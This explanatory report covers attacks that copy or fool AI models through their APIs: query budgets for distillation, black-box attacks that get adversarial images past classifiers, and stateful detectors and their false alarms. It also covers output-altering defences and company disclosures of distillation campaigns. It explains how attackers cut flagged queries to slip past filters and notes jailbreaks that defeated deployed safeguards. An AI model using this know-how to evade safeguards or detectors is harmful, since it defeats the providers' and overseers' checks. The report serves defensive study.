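A competitor can build a useful product without the original model's weights, and a small number of training examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's API to record how a Gemini model reasoned through them. They then chose 1,000 of these examples and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

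The main test was 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Qwen solved 8 of them before the training and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the researchers also lengthened its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The Gemini model solved 18. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two means little, but the jump from 8 to 15 is substantial. The trained model also improved on two larger tests.

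The figure of 1,000 understates the number of queries, however. Muennighoff and colleagues first obtained Gemini's answers to 59,029 questions. They then discarded questions with errors or bad formatting and those that smaller models could already solve, and sampled 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length. Choosing questions at random, or only by length or variety, lowered the score on the competition problems by around 30 percent on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. A copier could discard the easy questions before paying for answers, but could not know in advance which ones would produce long reasoning. The number of queries needed is therefore probably between 1,000 and 59,029.

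The result also depended on how much the open model already knew. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) revisits the experiment and concludes that the ability to reason was latent in Qwen's weights. If so, the examples taught Qwen to use knowledge it had, and 1,000 such examples would not give a weak model the same skill.

Larger training sets bring further gains, but at a diminishing rate. Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with one of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its own R1 model. DeepSeek's model solved about 73 percent of the competition problems, while theirs solved 57 percent. On a broader set of 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek's scored 94.3 percent and theirs 93.0 percent. The two models learned from different teacher models, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference.

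Copying several skills takes more varied questions. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) used 10,000 prompts, with 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 general requests. The student model scored 67.8 percent in mathematics and 91.5 percent in programming. When Jiang removed the teacher's reasoning steps from the training data, the mathematics score fell to 31.4 percent, but the programming score did not fall.

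In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) distinguish copying one skill from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. They say that copying the general ability needs questions from many fields and typically a much larger budget, but they give no figure. They expect copiers to concentrate on a few valuable skills, as Anthropic says the campaigns against its own models did.

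At the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier, an exchange with a 200-token question and a 500-token answer costs 2.7 cents. Jiang's 10,000 prompts would cost $270, the 59,029 questions about $1,600, and 800,000 examples $21,600. Collecting long reasoning would cost more, and would be possible only if the provider showed it. Even $21,600 is a small sum for a company that trains its own models.

### Fooling an image classifier

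Researchers have mostly used image classifiers to study how many queries an attacker needs to find one input that gets past a filter. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label that the classifier returns. To make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the attacker starts with a picture of a dog and changes it in small steps, each combining a random move sideways with a move towards the cat picture. If the classifier still returns "dog", the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries another. The image moves along the boundary between the two labels until it looks like the cat to a person but the classifier still labels it a dog.

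The method works but uses queries inefficiently. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it took an average of 1.2 million queries to get as close to the original picture as it could. An attacker rarely needs that much precision. In one example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that any person would recognise as a cat but the classifier still labelled a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities, although some of the altered pictures contained visible noise.

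Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to learn from the failed attempts as well. Their method first uses binary search to find a point on the boundary. It then tries B small random changes u_1, …, u_B around that point and records φ = +1 for each one that fools the classifier and φ = −1 for each one that does not. The average

(φ_1 u_1 + … + φ_B u_B) / B

points roughly away from the boundary, into the region where the classifier is wrong. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the original picture until the label flips, and repeats the process from the new boundary point.

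On small colour images, 1,000 queries were enough to fool the classifier in about 70 percent of cases without changing any pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries for the same success rate. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing just any mistake, and took Chen and colleagues 2,000 to 5,000 queries on similar images. They noted that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1,000 queries would take 34 seconds and 20,000 would take 11 minutes.

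### The price of a flag

All these counts treat queries as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that this is wrong for a filter whose job is to catch forbidden material. A harmless holiday photo costs the attacker almost nothing to upload, but a picture that the filter flags may cost the attacker the account. They propose measuring the cost as

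cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that the filter catches, c_0 is the basic price of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of being caught.

This greatly changes the cost of an attack. If a query costs a tenth of a cent, an account costs $10, and the provider closes an account after ten flags, each flag costs the attacker $1. The table applies these invented prices to the median query counts that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on ResNet-50. RayS is a later attack that changes whole blocks of pixels at once.

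| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost without penalties | Cost at $1 a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | $4.56 | $3,848 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | $1.75 | $955 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $244 |

The first two attacks limit the total change to the picture, while RayS limits the largest change to any pixel value. When HopSkipJump is measured by the largest change too, it needs 3,591 queries, which is still far more than RayS needs.

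Attackers can adapt to the penalties. Binary search lands on the flagged side of the boundary about half the time. An attacker can instead start on the safe side and move towards the boundary in small steps, stopping at the first flag. Locating the boundary to one part in a thousand takes about 10 queries with binary search, about 5 of them flagged, and up to 1,000 queries with small steps, only one of them flagged. Taking large steps first and then small ones requires about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

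This trade saves money with RayS. Debenedetti and colleagues cut its flags by more than half while making two to three times as many queries, which would reduce the $244 in the example to around $110. On a commercial detector of sexual images, flags fell from 172 to 79 per picture. For HopSkipJump, their version cut flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and multiplied unflagged queries by at least 350. At the prices in the example, it would save roughly $320 to $420 on flags but add $280 to $1,100 for unflagged queries, so it would seldom be worthwhile. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) improves on these attacks by adapting the search steps to the ratio between the two prices.

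In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports attacks that defeated two deployed safeguards, one after about 660,000 queries and the other after about 800,000. The institute ran the attacks from accounts exempt from bans.

Penalising users for flagged queries also penalises auditors. To measure how often a filter misses forbidden pictures, an auditor has to submit forbidden pictures. If the filter works well, 1,000 of them will produce nearly 1,000 flags, about four times as many as a RayS attack. An attacker can reduce the number of flags by approaching the filter's boundary carefully, but an auditor who did this would no longer be measuring how often the filter misses forbidden pictures.

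### Query budgets compared

The table lists the budgets in order of size. The last column gives the shortest time in which one account could use each budget under the lowest GPT-6 Astra limits of 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute. Prices for the distillation jobs are the estimates above, and the other prices come from the experiments or the price lists of the time.

| Attack | Source | Queries | Price | Shortest time |
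|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a model's number format | Zhang and colleagues | 1 | under 1 cent | immediate |
| Copy a small linear model | Tramèr and colleagues | 41 | under 10 cents | half a second |
| Fool an image classifier with RayS | Debenedetti and colleagues | 328 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Fool an image classifier with HopSkipJump | Debenedetti and colleagues | 1,752 | not reported | 21 seconds |
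| Copy a decision tree | Tramèr and colleagues | 4,013 | up to $20 | 48 seconds |
| Distil mathematics, programming and general skills | Jiang | 10,000 | $270 | 7 minutes |
| Distil mathematical reasoning | Muennighoff and colleagues | 59,029 | $1,600 | 41 minutes |
| Defeat a deployed safeguard | UK AISI | 660,000 and 800,000 | $330 and $210 | over 2 hours |
| Distil on the scale of DeepSeek's student model | Muennighoff and colleagues | 800,000 | $21,600 | 9 hours |
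| Find the width of ada | Carlini and colleagues | under 2 million | $1 | under 7 hours |
| Find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo | Carlini and colleagues | under 40 million | $200 to $800 | under 6 days |
| Recover the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo | Carlini and colleagues | under 400 million | $2,000 to $8,000 | under 8 weeks |

At current limits, only the two attacks on gpt-3.5-turbo might take longer than a day, and they yield the least useful information. A much stricter limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would stop more attacks. Distilling 800,000 examples through one account would take over two years, by which time the copied model would be obsolete. But collecting 59,029 answers would take only two months, and collecting Jiang's 10,000 would take ten days. An attacker with a hundred accounts could collect the 800,000 examples in eight days. An auditor with one account would need ten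 months to make the 300,000 queries it takes to find a one-in-100,000 fault.

No practical rate limit can stop the attacks that need the fewest queries. Copying a small model takes no more queries than a customer might send in an ordinary afternoon, and none of them has to contain anything forbidden. Fooling a filter also takes few queries, but many of them trigger flags, so a provider that counts flags is much more likely to stop the attack than one that counts queries.

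## Experiments on detecting attack traffic

A filter that checks each query alone can flag a forbidden picture, but it will miss someone who copies a model by asking harmless questions. Researchers have therefore built detectors that compare a customer's queries with earlier ones. They tested the first detectors on image classifiers and later ones on language models.

### Queries that are too close together

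*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for copying attacks. It relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The distances between an ordinary customer's pictures should follow a similar pattern. Many copiers, however, send a few real pictures and then artificial variations on them at chosen distances, so certain distances occur far more often than expected.

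For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. If W falls below a set threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

Two attacks that tried to copy a model for recognising handwritten digits sent 100 real pictures before turning to artificial ones. PRADA detected them after 120 to 140 queries and raised no false alarms. On a model that recognised traffic signs, one attack escaped detection until the developers tightened PRADA's threshold. The tighter threshold produced many false alarms on one kind of honest traffic, in which a car's camera photographed the same sign 30 times as the car approached. An auditor who sends many small variations of one picture would probably produce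 similar traffic.

PRADA also starts too late to catch the smallest attacks, since copying a linear model takes about 41 queries. *D-ADD* (2025) reports a larger gap in PRADA, which was of little use when attackers sent ordinary pictures from public collections instead of artificial ones. The distances between these pictures looked much like those between honest customers' queries.

An attacker searching for an input that fools a classifier sends many near-copies, which makes the attack easier to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for such searches. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists. The detector then averages the distances between a new picture's list and the 50 closest lists from the account's earlier pictures. If that average is too small,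 the provider closes the account.

In their tests, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. An attack called NES, which estimates gradients from many nearby points, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks averaged one alarm every 51 queries, which is about the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. If an account costs $10, as in the earlier example, a single Boundary Attack would use up $2,880 in accounts.

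Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of the classifier's training pictures would raise an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. With 50,000 training pictures, a customer who did this would set off about 50 alarms, and the first would close the account. The team acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate of false alarms.

*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that also works against attackers with many accounts, because it compares each submitted picture with those from all customers. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) summarises the procedure. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, turns segments of the picture into short codes and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. If the fingerprint is too close to an earlier one, the service rejects the query but leaves the account open.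 Blacklight often caught attacks after a handful of queries, although the attacks needed several thousand to succeed.

A shared store of fingerprints could also block honest customers. Two auditors who test a service on the same public pictures send identical queries, so the service would reject the second auditor's queries until the provider next cleared the store. Blacklight's developers assumed providers would clear it about once a day.

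Blacklight largely withstood the adapted attacks that its developers tried. Feng and colleagues later tested four detectors, including Blacklight and the one from Chen's team, and reported that stronger adaptive attacks raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0 percent to almost 100 percent. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms, a trade-off that Hooda and colleagues proved.

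Developers of several newer detectors nevertheless claimed to stop every query-based attack. Ali, Azad and colleagues re-examined these claims in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (CVPR Findings, 2026) and found some weaknesses that the detectors shared and others specific to each system. Randomly cropping and resizing each image before classifying it cut the attackers' success by up to 26.5 percent, so combining defences may work better than using a detector alone.

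### Comparing whole windows of text

Someone copying a language model may ask about many unrelated subjects, and each question could have come from an ordinary customer. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore judge a window of 1,500 queries as a whole. The queries can come from one account, a group of accounts or the provider's entire traffic over a short period.

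Their detector first converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the window with an equally large sample of past traffic that the provider believes to be honest. The comparison uses a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

(average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

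The similarity of two queries is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the average similarity within the past traffic is 0.3. If the new window contains the same mix of queries, the average similarity within the window and the average between the window and past traffic are also about 0.3, and the score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If the window consists of medical questions, its internal similarity might be 0.6 and its similarity to past traffic only 0.25, which gives 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. The score measures how unusual the mix of queries is, but not why someone sent them.

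To set the alarm threshold, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of honest samples and took the score that 95 percent of the pairs stayed below. With one comparison per window, this threshold should give a false positive rate of about 5 percent, and the rate was 5.3 percent. The detector compares each new window with 20 samples of past traffic and averages the scores, which makes the scores of honest windows vary less and lowered the rate to 0.3 percent.

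The team tested 14 pairings of attack traffic and ordinary traffic. The detector caught every window in which attack queries made up all, half or a quarter of the traffic. It caught 93.7 percent of windows when the share was 10 percent, and 59.0 percent when it was 5 percent.

The steep drop at the end follows from the formula. If a fraction ρ of the window comes from an attack, the average query moves away from ordinary traffic by only ρ times the full distance, and MMD squares that distance. The score is about 1/100 of its full value at 10 percent attack traffic and about 1/400 at 5 percent. A larger window helps because it reduces the random variation that hides a small signal. In a smaller test with five of the pairings, the detector caught 1.2 percent of the windows with 5 percent attack traffic when each window held 100 queries, and 74.4 percent when each held 1,500.

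The averages also hide large differences between attacks. When attack queries made up 5 percent of the window, the detector caught all the windows in two pairings of attack and ordinary traffic but only 4 percent in two others. In those two, the copier's questions used text from Wikipedia and the ordinary traffic consisted of general reading questions.

Liu and colleagues adapted several older methods to the same task. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of ordinary traffic. SEAT, originally a detector for image queries, counts unusually similar pairs of queries.

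| Detector | False positive rate | Caught at 5% attack queries | Caught at 10% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The false positive rate of 0.3 percent is based on about six false alarms in 2,100 windows of honest traffic, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The honest windows also came from the same collections of text as the reference traffic. A real service's traffic changes when a school term starts or a new product launches, and the detector would then compare today's customers with last month's. The detector also needs reference traffic that is free of attack queries. When attack queries made up 5 percent of the supposedly honest reference traffic, the false positive rate rose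 to 62.7 percent.

Even a correct alarm can implicate honest customers when a window mixes queries from several accounts. If a tenth of the window's 1,500 queries come from an attack, the detector does not distinguish them from the other 1,350.

### The same detector on other attacks

In October, a team with the same first author published a benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested MMD again on two kinds of copying. In one, the copier took 1,000 questions from a fixed pool, mostly prompts that people had typed into chatbots, with a fifth from public test sets. In the other, the copier started with three questions and expanded them into 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups to the model's answers.

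| Detector | Fixed pool: caught | Templates and follow-ups: caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

These tests used batches of only 50 queries, which partly explains the worse results. But in the earlier experiments MMD caught nearly all pure attack windows even when they held just 100 queries, so the natural-looking questions probably mattered more. The false positive rates are too rough to compare because the team had only four honest batches. PRADA's 25 percent means it flagged one of them.

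Both copiers wanted answers to train on, but they asked in different ways, so MMD missed one completely and caught the other every time. An auditor who follows up on a model's answers to find the limits of its knowledge may therefore be easier to detect than a copier working through a list of everyday questions.

### Auditors in the traffic

These experiments use benchmark questions as both attack traffic and ordinary traffic. In one of the 14 pairings used by Liu, Guo and Dong, the attacker took reading questions from SQuAD, a public test set, and wrapped each in a template, while the ordinary traffic consisted of SQuAD questions without the template. The detector caught all the attack windows, even those with only 5 percent attack queries, so it was presumably reacting to the template. Auditors use templates too, because someone who scores a model on SQuAD will usually attach the same instruction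 to every question so that a program can mark the answers.

The fixed pool in the October benchmark also includes questions from MMLU and GSM8K, two test sets that researchers routinely use to measure models' knowledge and arithmetic. A detector that can recognise someone who uses this pool to copy a model might therefore flag anyone running those tests.

None of the experiments described here used traffic from a real audit. Khilar's came closest, with benchmark runs that set off one monitor about as often as distillation did. The published false positive rates therefore apply to customers whose queries resemble past traffic. An auditor's queries are often different, especially when the auditor is looking for rare faults or testing a subject few customers ask about.

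### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 0.3 percent can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 windows and 20 of them are attacks. The other 99,980 produce about 300 false alarms. If the detector also catches all 20 attacks, there are about 320 alarms, and only 6 percent of them are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

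where π is the share of windows that are attacks, t is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, f matters far more than t. If the attackers' queries make up only 5 percent of each attack window, the detector catches about 12 of the 20 attacks, and about 4 percent of alarms are real. Mahalanobis distance would catch more of these diluted attacks, but it would also raise about 14,200 false alarms.

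For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.02 percent, or one window in 5,000. By the 3/n rule that auditors use for rare faults, showing that a detector meets this rate would take about 15,000 honest windows, or 22.5 million queries, without a single false alarm.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. If each window belonged to a different account, suspending every flagged account would cut off about 300 honest customers to stop 20 attackers. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before any enforcement, and a clear way to appeal. A full review of the 320 flagged windows would mean reading 480,000 queries, although a sample from each might be enough.

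The provider could also wait for a second alarm from the same account. This would clear almost all ordinary customers but not auditors, whose test suites will look just as unusual next week. If false alarms were purely random, only about one honest account would set off two in a row, and nearly all the remaining alarms would be real. But suppose 50 of the honest accounts belong to auditors whose templates always set off the detector. After the second check, the provider would have a list of 71 accounts, made up of 20 attackers, 50 auditors and one ordinary customer.

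### Changing the answers

A provider that cannot identify copiers may instead make its answers less useful for training. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang measured how well nine such defences protected the model and how much each harmed the service. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model standing in for a commercial one, and the student was a smaller model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of 500 mathematics problems that the student solved, and the percentage that were correct in the teacher's altered answers, which honest customers would also receive.

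| Defence | Student's score | Honest customers' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| Rewording answers as freely as possible | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Giving wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4 | 12.6 |

These defences all harmed honest customers more than they harmed the copier. Wrong answers lowered the student's score by about 1 point and the customers' by 18. Rewording also damaged computer code, reducing the teacher's score on programming problems from 98.8 to about 87, while the student's barely changed. Wrong answers made the student slightly worse at open-ended conversation, but a copier could check many of the mathematics answers and discard the wrong ones.

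Removing the reasoning was the only defence that greatly weakened the copy, but the customers' score of 12.6 is hard to interpret. Deleting the reasoning should leave the final answer intact, so the procedure may also have spoiled or lost many answers, which could explain some of the copy's decline. A service that lets its model reason in private and shows only a summary need not lose this accuracy, but its customers cannot check the full reasoning, which matters most to auditors.

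Deliberately wrong answers are even worse for an audit. An auditor who asked the 50,000 questions from the earlier example would record up to 15,000 errors inserted by the provider. The provider could alter answers only for suspicious accounts, as PRADA's developers suggested. But in the base-rate example, 94 percent of the flagged windows came from honest users, and an auditor among those users might publish a table of errors without knowing that ordinary customers never saw them.

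The October benchmark tested three subtler methods. Antidistillation sampling shifts the model's word choices towards ones that should harm a student, DOGe retrains part of the model for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites the finished answer. The team tried each against three copying methods with 1,000 queries. The student's average accuracy fell most, by 3.5 percentage points from 63.3 to 59.8 percent, when antidistillation sampling was used against the copying method with templates and follow-ups. In two of the nine combinations, the student's accuracy rose slightly.

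Other defences try to prove copying afterwards rather than prevent it. Some hide a statistical mark in the answers, hoping that a student model trained on them will pick it up. In the benchmark, such marks seldom left clear evidence. One test gave nearly the same result for a student trained on marked answers as for one trained on unmarked answers. Each result had a probability of about 3 in 100 million of arising by chance, so the test must have been detecting something other than the mark. Another method compared suspect models' answers with the original's. A copy scored higher than an unrelated model in only 2 of 12 comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

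Despite these results, altered outputs are already used commercially. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, revealed two such measures, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). One silently added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, and the other summarised the model's reasoning between steps.

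### Stating the budget

Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that nobody can judge whether such a defence works without first specifying what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by three things. The query budget, Q, is the total number of calls to the model. The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile, P, covers what the API accepts, what the provider does to each answer, and what the API returns, such as text alone or text with log probabilities.

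It matters to separate the number of queries (Q) from the number of distinct questions (D) because they have different limits. More queries cost money and may run into rate limits, whereas good new questions take work to write. Most earlier tests assumed, for no particular reason, that the attacker asks each question once and trains on the answers, which makes Q equal to D.

The measured effect of antidistillation sampling depends heavily on the query budget used in the test. Its developers tested it with 5,231 questions, each asked once. It reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 percent, but also lowered the teacher's own by 20 percent. When Libon and colleagues doubled the query budget without adding any questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest of the five settings they tried. With a larger budget and one extra input option that some commercial APIs offer,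 it recovered almost completely at all five.

A lower query limit would not necessarily solve the problem. If a defence spoils some answers, honest customers have to ask again, so the provider must set the limit high enough to allow repeat queries. Someone using an ordinary account to copy the model gets the same limit.

The argument also applies to detectors. MMD achieved its perfect score on pure attack traffic with windows of 1,500 queries. The 1,000-query copying runs in the October benchmark would not have filled one such window, and Jiang's 10,000 prompts would fill fewer than seven. Blacklight's early results cover only the attacks that its developers tried, and stronger attacks later defeated it.

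Providers could state the same three quantities for auditors. A useful claim about a detector would include whether an auditor could send the 300,000 queries needed to find a one-in-100,000 fault, using a fixed template and one named account, without losing access or receiving altered answers. None of the detection experiments described here measured this.

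## What AI companies report about attacks on their models

Researchers carried out the attacks in those experiments, but companies that sell access to their models have also faced real attacks. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts to copy their models.

### The February disclosures

Anthropic gave the most detail. It accused three Chinese laboratories of obtaining over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's total is two and a half times the number of answers that Muennighoff and colleagues collected to teach a model mathematical reasoning.

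Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers.

Hundreds of accounts sent variations of a single prompt, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, tens of thousands of times. Anthropic lists the signs of an attack as a huge volume of queries on a few subjects, repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. An auditor running a large programming benchmark could show all of these signs, but would seldom show the coordination that Anthropic found among the DeepSeek accounts, which shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at synchronised times.

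Anthropic identified the laboratories from evidence outside the text of the queries: internet addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says this evidence led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Karchmer's theorem on the limits of monitoring does not cover evidence from outside the query text.

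OpenAI made a narrower accusation in a 12 February memo to the US House Select Committee on China. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions through "obfuscated third-party routers", and that the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The quoted passages give no count of queries or accounts. OpenAI's public threat report for the same month, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains case studies of scams and influence operations but none of distillation.

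Google described a smaller case, in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to make it reveal its reasoning. According to TechInformed, Google said such activity could lead to takedowns and legal action. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's publication a self-assessment that cast the company as both victim and hero.

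### Larger campaigns since February

In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the letter reported 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Three months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At least 122 million of these cannot have been in the June count, so either the traffic grew sharply after 5 June or Anthropic had at first missed much of it.

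Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 to the electronics company Xiaomi in 20 days.

Some of this traffic was real people's questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept copies for training. Khilar's analysis suggested that an attacker who did this might escape detection. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Buying transcripts requires no new queries, so a limit on the buyer's accounts cannot prevent it.

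If Anthropic is right, the forwarding also undermines audits of the Chinese models, because black-box access lets auditors assess a model only if the answers come from that model. Someone who tested Moonshot's Kimi through its API during the forwarding may have been measuring Claude.

### How much each account sent

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. If each answer is 500 tokens long, a customer in Anthropic's lowest standard tier could get 670 answers from Claude Fable 5.2 in a little over three minutes. The table shows the same calculation for other campaigns, using the rounded figures Anthropic published.

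| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | not given | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
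| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

Every known daily average is below 1,000 queries per account, so the strict limit considered earlier would have had little effect on these campaigns, even at Alibaba's peak. The same limit would delay an auditor looking for rare faults by months. Even a lifetime cap of 670 queries per account would have allowed almost the whole February total if the proxies had spread the queries evenly across accounts. Under that cap, an auditor would need 12 accounts to compare rejection rates of 10 and 12 percent, and 448 to look for a one-in-100,000 fault.

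Some accounts sent more queries than the averages suggest. Anthropic's February announcement reports that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 queries each. Bans may also have lowered the averages by cutting accounts off early. A low cap would have forced Moonshot to open more accounts, but the proxy services sell those.

### Replies and criticism

Chinese officials have answered the accusations more readily than the accused companies. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute,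 accuses Anthropic of kicking away the ladder to keep its monopoly. Anthropic added SenseTime to the companies it accuses in September.

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but its complaint is about false accounts, stolen cards and breach of its terms, which the ministries' general defence of distillation does not address.

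The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss, because American laboratories trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that this objection needs an answer. It also accepts that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a given campaign improved the copier's model. Anthropic says its research found that distillation brings significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That finding is consistent with the published experiments but does not show what any one laboratory gained.

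Anthropic also has an interest in how governments interpret the evidence. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in its February announcement it presents the campaigns as a further reason for these restrictions. This is a reason to want someone outside the company to check the figures, though it does not make them wrong.

### How much the evidence proves

The company reports are good evidence of attackers' tactics. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and a company inventing a story would hardly need details such as MiniMax's switch to the new model. The totals are less certain because they cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found, and the jump in Alibaba's figures suggests that a provider may miss much of the activity or discover it late.

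Attribution is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic has described the kinds of evidence it has but has not published the underlying records, and the proxy services make it hard to tell one customer's requests from another's. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the claims in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The advisory is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the agencies may have relied partly on technical evidence that Anthropic shares with the authorities.

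The advisory also contains mistakes that anyone can check. Its list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also lists GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers as a free download, among the models that Moonshot distilled. These mistakes do not refute the main accusation, but they show that the agencies did not check the details carefully.

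None of these disclosures gives a false positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether a company that banned 24,000 fraudulent accounts also wrongly banned, say, 1,000 researchers.

### What companies and governments have done

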